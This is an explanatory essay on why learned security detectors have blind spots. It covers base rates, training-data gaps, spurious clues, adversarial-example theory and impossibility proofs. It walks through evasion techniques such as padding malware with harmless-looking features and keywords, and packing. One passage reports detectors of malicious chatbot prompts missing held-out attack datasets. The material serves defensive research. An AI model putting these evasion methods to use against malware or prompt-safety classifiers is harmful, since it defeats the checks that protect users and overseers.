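# Do learned detectors always have blind spots, and how should defences be designed around them?

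## What is a learned detector, and what counts as a blind spot?

A learned detector is a model trained on examples that scores each input and flags those above a threshold. Companies and governments use them to catch malware, spam, card fraud, network break-ins, machine-written text and malicious prompts to chatbots. In each case, someone wants the harmful input to get through and can change it. Security researchers have held since at least 2010 that every detector has blind spots, meaning classes of harmful inputs that it consistently lets through. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the claim means, which depends on how a detector works.

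### Training, score and threshold

In *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2017) built a small malware detector that shows the usual steps. They took 100,000 Windows programs, each labelled malicious or harmless. Without running the programs, they turned each one into a list of 2,350 numbers describing its size, its internal sections, the system functions it imports, the readable text it contains and how often each byte value occurs. A training algorithm then used these lists and labels to fit a model, a large set of small decision trees whose outputs are added together, so that malicious files tended to score high and harmless ones low. The model had an "area under the curve" of 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 96% of the time.

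Someone has to choose the threshold that turns the score into a decision. Anderson and colleagues chose 0.9, a cautious setting that keeps false alarms rare.

Some learned detectors train on known attacks. Others train only on normal behaviour and flag departures from it, so they need no examples of attacks. Stide, an early example from the University of New Mexico, monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. During training it stores every run of, say, six consecutive calls that occurs in normal use. Later it slides a window of the same length over the program's calls and marks each window 0 if that run is in the store and 1 if it isn't. It raises an alarm when many 1s occur close together.

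*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares anomaly detection with "signature detection", its term for systems that look for behaviour defined in advance as bad. Signature detection catches known attacks promptly but has trouble with new ones. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual as suspect, so it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but an attacker may be able to train the system to treat an attack as ordinary. A model trained on labelled attacks is closer to signature detection. It can generalise to variants of the attacks in its training data, which a fixed signature cannot, but it still depends on attacks that somebody has already collected.

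### What the threshold costs

Suppose a detector scans a million files a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious and 999,000 are harmless. Its miss rate (the share of harmful inputs it passes) is 5%, and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags) is 1%. It then catches 950 malicious files, misses 50, and raises 9,990 false alarms. Fewer than one in eleven of its alarms is real, even though many people would describe the detector as 95% or 99% accurate.

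Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example just given. The rates in the other two rows are invented, but the direction of change is correct.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2% | 5% | 980 | 20 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 5% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
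| Higher | 20% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection with less favourable numbers. The example assumes a million log records a day and two intrusions that each affect ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion can flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records. If it flags one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. Based on studies of alarms in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson suspected that operators would stop responding well before the share of real alarms fell that low, though nobody had tested this on security staff.

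Published detectors have not come close to that standard. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts most machine-learning intrusion detectors at a false-positive rate of around one in 100, and a rare few at one in 1,000. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors, with most thresholds set at a 1% false-positive rate, as in the middle row. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on detecting malicious commands, recommends keeping the extra false alarms and having analysts review them, because tuning a detector to remove them risks missing real attacks.

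A detector with its threshold set low enough to flag everything has no blind spots, but it would raise 999,000 false alarms a day. So the claim that learned detectors always have blind spots is only interesting for detectors with a tolerable false-positive rate.

### Chance, drift and blind spots

The 50 misses in the middle row could be unrelated files that each happened to look harmless, or they could make up an entire malware family. The average miss rate is 5% either way, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. If the misses are unrelated, an attacker who finds one can reuse that file until a defender blocks it, after which each new file has a 5% chance of getting through. If they are a family, an attacker who discovers this can send only files from that family, and the detector will miss all of them.

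Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) define a blindspot formally in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Let *f* be the model, *D* the data and *p* a measure of performance, such as the share of true cases the model finds. A blindspot is a set Ψ within *D* for which *p*(*f*, Ψ) ≪ *p*(*f*, *D* \ Ψ), and whose members share a feature that a person could name. Without the last condition, any collection of the model's errors could count as a blindspot. For example, if a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, selecting only the other 10% would make it look as if the model always fails on such pictures. The paper is about image classifiers, and for an attacker the shared feature need not be one that a person would notice, but the attacker must be able to reproduce it.

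Stide supplies an unusually exact case. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, wanted to know why the detector seemed to need windows of at least six calls. Imagine an attack that leaves a run of six calls never seen in normal use, although every shorter stretch inside it is familiar. With a window of five or fewer, each window matches something in the store, and the output is 0 from beginning to end. Lowering the threshold cannot help, because there is no signal for it to catch. With a window of six the run shows up at once. Tan and Maxion found one recorded intrusion with exactly this shape, and it accounted for the mysterious six. They also tested a detector that used the probability of each call given the calls before it, and it picked up the same kind of sequence at every window length they tried. The blind spot was a property of stide, then, and not of the attack. (They were careful to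 add that nobody had shown that the telltale run came from the attack itself. Thin training data could also have produced it.)

Drift is a different problem, in which the inputs a detector receives change over time and its training data becomes out of date. Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), and abrupt drift is the easiest to spot. Ponte and colleagues measured drift and evasion separately. For drift, they tested each detector on files collected five years after its training data, in four-month slices. For evasion, they altered malicious files, increasing the number of bytes they could change. Most of the deep neural networks did well only right after deployment, while models built on hand-designed features held up better on both tests.

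In practice, drift and blind spots are hard to separate, since attackers cause much of the drift. *Trident* (2026), on malware detection, describes attackers who modify their programs as defenders patch software and update detectors. If a new malware family appears and the detector passes all of it, drift has caused a blind spot. The usual remedy for drift is to label recent samples and retrain. That may close this gap, but it does nothing about a class of inputs that the detector would have passed when it was first trained and that nobody has yet thought to label.

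### Attackers and what they can do

An evasion attack changes a harmful input so that a trained detector passes it, even though it still does harm. Anderson's slides, *Bot vs. Bot* (2017), illustrate this with a malicious program whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.49 after a few structural changes that don't affect its behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before deployment.

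An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to evade it. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) argued that defenders should plan for such attackers. Researchers at the time mostly tested new detectors on attacks that were already popular. Wagner and Soto warned that a detector that sells well may become ineffective because attackers will routinely learn to evade it. Good results against known attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop an adaptive attacker.

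Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, and it matters whether the answer is a score or only "flagged" or "passed". NIST calls the cases in between grey-box. Researchers disagree about which assumption to test under. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) dismisses white-box attacks on deployed intrusion detectors as unrealistic, since outsiders have no access to the model. Wagner and Soto assumed that attackers would know how the detector works, arguing that the workings of any widely used product leak. NIST justifies white-box tests on the grounds that they measure the worst case. That seems the better reason, because it holds whether or not the model ever leaks. But a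 white-box test can't predict how often real attackers will succeed.

The attack set is the collection of changes to an input that a defender assumes an attacker can make. Anderson and colleagues allowed up to twenty changes per file, drawn from a list of operations intended to keep the program working. Ponte and colleagues counted the bytes that an attacker replaced or inserted. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, used a price instead of a fixed limit. If *a* is the input the attacker would ideally send and *x* is an altered version, the cost of the alteration is

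*A*(*x*) = Σ *c*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the measured features and *c*ᵢ is what it costs the attacker to move feature *i* by one unit. For a spammer, losing an adjective is cheap and losing the link to the shop is not. The lowest cost at which some altered version gets past the detector is then a measure of how well the detector resists evasion. Any statement that a detector is robust refers to some attack set or cost of this kind, including when nobody has written it down.

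### Where the claim comes from

NIST traces evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, showed how to get past simple spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found efficient ways to construct inputs that evade detection by a wider range of models, including neural networks.

Nelson and colleagues make the general claim in their introduction that "all known detection techniques have blind spots", meaning classes of miscreant activity that go undetected. They assume this rather than argue for it. Their theorems concern how few queries an attacker needs to find a way past certain simple classifiers that requires little change to the attack. "All known" covers only the techniques known in 2010, so the claim leaves open whether someone could build a detector without blind spots.

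Hyrum Anderson, then technical director of data science at the security company Endgame, dropped that qualification in July 2017, at the time of the Black Hat security conference. He told Dark Reading, in *Using AI to Break Detection Models*, "All machine learning models have blind spots. All of them." The slides for his Black Hat talk describe these blind spots as "modeling error".

The experiment behind the talk was much narrower than the slogan. Anderson and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to choose changes that would get malware past the detector with the 0.9 threshold, using only the detector's verdicts. It succeeded on 16% of 200 held-out test files, compared with 13% for changes chosen at random. The researchers expected even these rates to be generous, because the program and the detector used the same 2,350 features. This is decent evidence that one detector passed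 some altered malware, and that an attacker needed no great skill to produce it. It cannot support "all of them", and most of the test files never got through. Anderson was also more hopeful than the quotation suggests, advising defenders in the slides to attack their own models to "discover and fix blind spots".

### Four claims in one

"Every detector has blind spots" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often gets used for another:

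1. Some harmful inputs pass, as a class and not by chance, at a false-positive rate the defender can live with.
2. An attacker can find them at a bearable cost.
3. They still do harm.
4. They remain after the defender has hardened the detector.

Nelson and colleagues assumed that some harmful inputs get past the detector and studied how hard they are to find. A blind spot that takes years of queries to find would be real but would hardly matter to most defenders. Even a tiny blind spot matters if a spammer can find it in an afternoon, since the spammer will then send everything through it.

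Checking that the inputs still do harm is the step experimenters most easily skip. Anderson and colleagues criticised an earlier attack whose designers reported complete success against a malware detector. The designers had altered only the list of numbers that represents a file and had never produced a working malicious program. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their own work. Their algorithms choose points in the space of features, but a real attacker must then make an email or file whose features match the chosen point, which is generally difficult.

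The claim that hardened detectors still have blind spots has a weak and a strong reading. In the weak reading, hardening fails to remove the blind spot it was meant to fix. A defender can test this quickly by running the old attack again. In the strong reading, hardening removes that blind spot, but the repaired detector has another, and so will the next one. This reading covers detectors that nobody has built yet, so it needs either a proof or a long record of repaired detectors that still had blind spots.

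## Why does learning from examples leave blind spots?

A learned detector learns only from its training examples and their labels. If the examples leave out a kind of attack, the detector will have the same gap, and if an irrelevant detail happens to accompany harm in them, the detector will rely on that coincidence. Blind spots can arise in several ways, and a remedy for one kind often doesn't help with another.

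### Gaps in the training data

No set of examples covers everything an attacker could send, and the gaps can cause many errors, as they do with packed programs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores it when it runs. Software companies use packers to protect their code, and malware authors use them to hide theirs. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) packed a large collection of harmless and malicious programs with widely used packers and trained detectors on the results, leaving out one packer at a time. For three of the packers, the detector wrongly flagged between 44% and 83% of the harmless programs packed with the omitted packer as malicious. A detector trained on all the packers still missed 42% of the packed malware they had collected in the wild.

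So errors outside the training data can go either way, but an attacker needs only the misses.

Detectors of malicious prompts have the same weakness. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, some harmless and some meant to make a chatbot misbehave, and trained detectors on a language model's internal activity as it processed them. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the area under the curve was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held back each dataset in turn for testing. The detector missed 57% of one held-back collection of harmful requests. It caught 99% of another, but a detector built the same way on a smaller model caught none of it.

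### Harmless by default

A detector has to score every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Training doesn't determine those scores, so they depend on the kind of model. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, compared two kinds. Some models draw a closed boundary around the known malware and pass everything outside it, so an attacker only has to make a file that differs enough from known malware. Other models draw the boundary around the known harmless files, so the attacker has to imitate a harmless file. Biggio and colleagues use "blind spots" narrowly, to mean regions with little data that the model labels legitimate.

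They illustrated this with a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, where the 3s stood for malware. They altered the pixels of a 3 until the model reliably classified it as a 7, although the altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

An attacker without full knowledge of the model takes a risk by targeting regions with little training data, because a substitute model that the attacker has trained may give a different answer there from the real detector. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term to their attack that steers it towards regions full of harmless examples, where the two models are more likely to agree.

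### What the features leave out

Write φ(*x*) for the list of numbers that a detector computes from input *x*. If a harmful input *x* and a harmless input *x*′ produce the same list, then any model *f* that works from the list must treat them alike:

φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) implies *f*(φ(*x*)) = *f*(φ(*x*′)).

Stide with a window of five system calls had a blind spot for one attack, because every five-call sequence in the attack also occurred in normal use.

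To create an extreme case, Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts a whole program, so that the only features that differ between two packed files come from the encrypted bytes. A detector trained and tested on such files could not tell the malicious ones from the harmless ones. Ordinary packers hide less. *Delphi Scanner* (2026), which describes a detector based on the system functions a program imports, reports a miss rate about five percentage points higher for packed malware than for unpacked.

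Sometimes designers discard evidence that the detector needs. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for code in which data can overflow the memory set aside for it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues pointed out in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) that its preparation step cuts each piece of code to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with generic labels. This often removes the size of the memory block, without which it is impossible to tell whether the data fit. Yet the network had an area under the curve of 0.984. Arp and colleagues found that it relied on brackets, commas and the generic number labels, and concluded that it was using accidental patterns in the dataset.

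### Clues that go with harm without causing it

Accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples are common, because researchers often get the two from different places. Arp and colleagues trained two Android malware detectors on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. They then repeated the test with both kinds of app from Google's store. The miss rate rose from 4% to 15% for one detector and from 12% to 27% for the other. The detectors had partly learned where an app came from, and one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app had been the web address of Google's store.

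Packing can mislead a detector in the same way. Aghakhani and colleagues trained one on harmless programs packed with one group of packers and malicious programs packed with another. It then passed anything packed with the first group and flagged anything packed with the second, whether or not the program was malicious. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, examined the features that mattered most to several malware detectors and judged that 85–90% of those features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. In one experiment the top feature was usually a four-byte sequence left by a common compiler. It occurred in 3,018 of 4,396 harmless programs but in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones, because packing had scrambled it.

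### A linear detector worked by hand

A linear detector shows how an attacker can use clues like these. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features it finds. The weights here are invented:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Alters another program's memory | +4 |
| Starts itself whenever the computer starts | +2 |
| Has compressed code | +1 |
| Has code for drawing windows and menus | −2 |
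| Names a publisher and version | −1 |
| Includes help text | −1 |

The score is *s*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it isn't. The detector flags any program that scores 4 or more.

A malicious program with the first three features and none of the others scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Its author adds window-drawing code that never runs, and the score falls to 5. Adding a publisher's name lowers it to 4, which still sets off the alarm. Adding help text lowers it to 3, and the program passes. It still alters other programs' memory and still starts when the computer does, because the author has removed nothing.

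An attacker can evade the detector by adding features if the available negative weights can lower the score by more than its distance from the threshold. Here the score has to fall by more than 3, and the three harmless features together lower it by 4.

The defender could lower the threshold to 3, which would catch the altered program but also flag a simple backup tool that starts with the computer and has compressed code. Removing the negative weights would stop additions from lowering the score, an idea that *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) develops. But the detector has those weights because they prevent false alarms. Without them, a debugger that alters another program's memory and has all three harmless features would score 4 instead of 0, and the detector would flag it.

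Many detectors examine a file without running it, so code that never runs can affect their verdict. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) describes this as a limitation of all such "static" methods.

Biggio and colleagues carried out the same attack on a real linear detector, which counted about 100 keywords in PDF files. Removing objects from a PDF can break it, but adding them is easy, so the researchers allowed only additions. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past the detector. The attack was simple because a linear detector's weights are the same for every file. The attacker adds the most helpful keyword until its count reaches the limit, then moves on to the next. Neural networks resisted a plain attack better, but were much easier to evade when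 the attack also imitated typical harmless files. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes a more recent attack, in which a neural network picks a handful of imported functions to add to a malicious program and removes none.

### Attackers change the statistics

The negative weight for help text was correct when the model learned it. Suppose that 40% of the harmless programs in the training data include help text and only 4% of the malicious ones do. A detector that adds up logarithms of likelihood ratios would give help text a weight of ln(0.04/0.40) ≈ −2.3. If every malware author starts adding help text, the correct weight becomes ln(1/0.40) ≈ +0.9, a mild sign of harm, but the deployed detector still uses −2.3.

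Biggio and colleagues trace the problem to machine learning's standard assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. Drift can break this assumption unintentionally, but an attacker breaks it deliberately and picks the features whose weights help most. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on harmless and malicious programs that had gone through the same packers, and its error rate was low. They then found byte sequences that were more common in harmless programs and added them to malware without changing what the malware did. For every malicious program the detector had caught, they made a version that got past it.

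How far a clue can be trusted therefore depends on who controls it. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted network traffic, gives the example of the server name that a program sends when it opens a connection. The name can be a reliable clue to which app is running, but it is a fragile clue for identifying malware, which can vary the name to escape detection.

### Fragile patterns or plain defects?

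Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers fail for much the same reason. Small changes that a person would not notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and many researchers had treated this as a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues thought that the changes alter real patterns in the data. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let a feature *f* turn each input into a number. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

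E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ in the attack set Δ(*x*):

E[inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, with the infimum taken over δ in Δ(*x*).

In the linear example, help text is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a model learns fragile features along with robust ones.

To test this, the researchers slightly altered photographs of ten kinds of object so that a trained network mistook each object for a different kind, chosen at random. They labelled each photograph with the network's mistaken answer, so the collection looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on this collection still classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a second version, the wrong label followed a fixed rule, so that everything a person could recognise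 in a photograph pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still got 43.7% right. The alterations must have contained patterns that also help distinguish the objects in ordinary photographs.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that faint traces of robust features could explain some of this, and attributed to them at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. This explanation is weaker for the fixed-rule version, where any such traces would favour the wrong answer.

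Nakkiran (2019) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, after looking for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the altered images learned almost nothing about real ones. Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, which was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task with a huge margin, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer when the brightness changed by about 1%. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause, and that fixing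 such defects would leave the fragile features in place.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind of failure is. They trained four more copies of an attacked network from different random starting points, then measured how far the altered image moved the copies' average output. A value of 1 means the output moved as far as it would between two ordinary images of the two classes, so the attack used a pattern that all the networks had learned. A value near 0 means the attack found a defect in one network. The table shows how many successful attacks count as defects at a strict cut-off of 0.01 and a loose one of 0.10. One unit of change is 1/255 of the brightness range.

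| Largest change to a pixel | Images the network still got right | Defects, strict | Defects, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3 units | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 units | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8 units | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Defects make up a large share of the weakest attacks, most of which fail. Once the attacker can change enough to succeed almost every time, nearly all the successes use fragile patterns. Crawford and colleagues also tried a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. At one unit of change, this method cut the loose share of defects from 64.3% to 27.8%, but fragile patterns remained as easy to alter.

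There is probably no sharp line between the two kinds, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge, so the percentages depend on the cut-off. These figures also come from image classifiers, where the attacker has to keep changes tiny, whereas a malware author can often add as much as they like. If the trend in the table carries over to malware detectors, fragile patterns should account for most evasions, but this experiment did not test that. There is also no consensus on the basic mechanism, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they suggest that storing more features than a network can keep separate makes it vulnerable, because the features interfere with one another.

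### What more data would cure

More or cleaner data should help most with defects like the one in Nakkiran's black-and-white example, which came from a limited sample and wrong labels. More data also fills gaps in the training set, but only one at a time. When Aghakhani and colleagues added more packed harmless programs to the training set, false alarms and missed malware both stayed fairly low for the packers included. The added programs didn't help with packers left out of the training set, and malware authors often write their own packers.

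Training on more ordinary files does little to correct regions that a detector labels harmless by default, because ordinary files rarely fall there. Biggio and colleagues suggested penalising the detector for labelling such regions harmless, but expected this to cause more false alarms.

More data from the same sources would only confirm a misleading clue. Changing the mix of data sometimes works. Arp and colleagues studied programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, and found that they relied on unused template code that contestants in a programming competition had pasted into every entry. Removing the templates from the test files cut accuracy by 48%. After retraining without the templates, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original figure. Mohammed and Zhang were less successful. They ran six experiments, raising the packed share of their harmless programs from none to all. The compiler's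 leftover bytes lost their importance, but data from digital signatures, which the malware mostly lacked, became the most important clue and remained so through the last experiment. All the malware in these experiments was packed, so they can't show what a detector would learn from unpacked malware. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a model ignore which dataset a prompt came from, and none closed the gap. One reason may be that the signals for dataset and for harm partly overlap, so removing one damages the other.

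More data cannot restore information that the features leave out, so the defender has to measure something else, for instance by running the program and watching what it does. More ordinary data does not remove fragile patterns either, because they are true of the population that the data come from. They stop being true when attackers change their behaviour, and a defender who waits for examples of the new behaviour will always be late. Biggio and colleagues proposed generating the attacks in advance and adding them to the training set.

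## Do mathematical proofs show that blind spots are unavoidable?

Adding generated attacks to the training set can remove a blind spot only if a detector without that blind spot exists and training can find it. Four impossibility proofs bear on whether these conditions can be met, but none shows that the detectors people use must have blind spots at a tolerable false-positive rate. The oldest, from 1984, applies to every program that looks for viruses. The newest, from July 2025, applies to filters for chatbot prompts and comes closest to proving that blind spots are unavoidable.

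### No program recognises every virus

Fred Cohen defined a computer virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he proved that no program can always decide correctly whether another program is a virus.

Suppose that a detector *D* could do this. Someone could then write a program *C* that runs *D* on itself and does the opposite of what *D*'s output implies. If *D* labels *C* a virus, *C* infects nothing, so it isn't one. If *D* labels *C* "not a virus", *C* infects other programs, so it is one. *D* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Cohen published the theory and several experiments in a journal three years later, in *Computer Viruses* (1987).

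Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion by another route. For any program *P*, he builds a new program that runs *P* and then infects a file. *P* might infect files itself, so he redirects everything it writes to temporary copies. The new program then infects a file only if *P* finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. The same argument works for almost any other behaviour, so changing the definition of malware doesn't help.

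The proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a detector could run a program until the program finished or repeated a state. But a machine with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so this method is useless in practice.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only one wrong answer. A detector could be right about every program anyone has ever written and wrong only about *C*. That mistake may also be a false alarm, because *C* does no harm if *D* flags it. A detector that flags every program it cannot clear makes no mistakes other than false alarms. Such a detector could flag everything, or it could pass only programs that have no means of writing to files. Neither would miss a virus, but even the second would flag most useful software.

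So Cohen's result doesn't prove that every detector has blind spots, because blind spots are misses, not false alarms. It would if someone also showed that a detector without misses must raise too many false alarms on ordinary software. Experience suggests this is often true, but it isn't part of the theorem.

Cohen also claimed that for every virus there is a detector that catches it, and for every detector there is a virus that evades it, which is closer to the modern slogan. The example was a detector that looks for a fixed marker at the start of a file, which a virus evades by using a different marker. This example doesn't prove the claim, and a detector that flags everything is a counterexample to the second half. Cohen advised accepting some false positives and false negatives, and raising an alarm when a program does something rare in normal use, but warned that an attacker who knows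 the alarm threshold can stay below it.

### Little room away from the boundary

Cohen's proof relies on a program written to contradict the detector. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to explain why ordinary inputs would be vulnerable too.

A detector that works from *n* numbers treats each input as a point in *n* dimensions. In the simplest version of the theorem, all the points lie on a sphere of radius 1. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each label. Choose a class *c* whose region covers at most half of the sphere, and draw a random input from that class. Then, with probability at least

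1 − *V*_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2),

the classifier either mislabels the input already or gives a different label to some point within distance ε of it.

Here ε is the farthest the attacker can move the input, measured along the surface of the sphere. The density constant *V*_c is how many times denser class *c* is at its most crowded point than it would be if spread evenly over the sphere, so an evenly spread class has a constant of 1. The formula does not depend on the classifier, so the bound holds however the classifier was trained.

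The proof starts from the part of the sphere that the classifier does not label *c*, which covers at least half of the sphere. Adding every point within distance ε of this part gives a region that, by the isoperimetric inequality, is at least as big as a half-sphere enlarged in the same way. In high dimensions an enlarged half-sphere covers nearly the whole sphere, because almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Only the points outside the enlarged region are safe, since they are labelled *c* and no point within distance ε of them has a different label. They make up at most √(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. Class *c* is at most *V*_c times as dense there as a uniform distribution, so the safe share of the class is at most *V*_c times this bound.

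For *n* = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −999 × 0.01 / 2 = −4.995, and exp(−4.995) is about 0.00677. Multiplying by √(π/8), about 0.627, gives 0.00424, so the bound is 1 − 0.00424 *V*_c. A move of 0.1 is small, since two random points on such a sphere are typically about 1.57 apart.

| Density constant *V*_c | Share of the class sure to be mislabelled or within 0.1 of another label |
|---|---|
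| 1 | at least 99.6% |
| 10 | at least 95.8% |
| 100 | at least 57.6% |
| 200 | at least 15.1% |
| 236 or more | no guarantee |

The result is very strong for a class spread evenly over the sphere, but very little crowding raises the density constant to 236. The points within 85 degrees of a pole cover nearly half of an ordinary globe, but less than 1/300 of a sphere in 1,000 dimensions. A class spread evenly over that region in 1,000 dimensions has a density constant above 300, so the bound gives no guarantee.

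The bound tightens quickly as ε or *n* grows. At ε = 0.2 the density constant could reach about 760 million before the guarantee disappeared. But detectors with more features are not always easier to evade, because the density constant usually grows with the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Replacing each pixel with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions. It also doubles the distance an attacker has to move, in line with the size of the enlarged picture, so the fundamental limit stays the same. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072. The photographs, which are more varied, were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training.

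Another version of the result covers inputs whose values all lie between 0 and 1, when an attacker can change at most *k* of them. This is closer to the situation of a malware author who can alter a limited number of features. The guaranteed share is 1 − 2*U*_c · exp(−*k*²/*n*), where *U*_c is the highest density of the class and *n* is the number of values in each input. If the attacker can change 100 values out of 1,000, the guaranteed share falls to zero when *U*_c reaches about 11,000.

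Besides the density constant, there are two difficulties in applying this to a real detector. The theorem assumes the attacker can change an input in any direction, but a malware author can often only add features, not remove them. It also counts any change of label as a success, even if the altered input is now harmless.

The bound's relevance to defence also depends on which label covers the smaller part of the space. If a detector passes unfamiliar inputs by default, the flagged region is probably the smaller one, and the bound applies to harmful inputs. If it flags unfamiliar inputs by default, the bound may apply only to harmless inputs, which would then lie close to inputs that the detector flags. Few attackers want to turn a harmless file into a flagged one. Shafahi and colleagues discuss a similar way around the bound, letting the classifier answer "don't know", but point out that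 an attacker could still push inputs into that category. If the detector flagged "don't know" inputs, this would not help an attacker evade detection, but the detector would also flag every new kind of harmless input.

Shafahi and colleagues called the question in their title "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, lists several other inevitability proofs that use the same geometry, as well as attempts to estimate the limit for real datasets by measuring how concentrated the data are.

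### Data that escape the bound

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines this dependence on the data. People reliably recognise objects in photographs despite small changes to the images, so at least one robust classifier of photographs exists. Any general proof that no robust classifier exists must therefore rely on an assumption that is false for photographs.

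They first proved that a robust classifier requires concentrated data. Suppose a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs when an attacker can move each one by ε. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of the inputs must lie in a region of volume at most *C* · exp(−*n*ε), where *C* is the volume of everything the classifier assigns to that class. With *n* = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, exp(−100) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This requirement is less demanding than it looks, because volumes shrink very fast in high dimensions. Shortening every side of a 1,000-dimensional cube by 10% leaves about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of its volume.

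Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also required the classes to be separated. If each class has its own region, and almost no inputs from one class lie within 2ε of another class's region, then a robust classifier exists. It assigns every input within ε of a class's region to that class, with some care where these enlarged regions overlap.

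Their example uses the same sphere as before. One class lies within distance 0.1 of a point *P*, and its density grows without limit towards *P*. The other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class has an infinite density constant, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. Pal and colleagues separate the classes with a flat cut at distance 0.1 from *P*. Moving the cut out to 0.2 gives even better protection, because no change of 0.1 can then take an input of the first class across it. The only inputs of the second class at risk are those within 0.3 of *P*, which in 1,000 dimensions make up less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the class.

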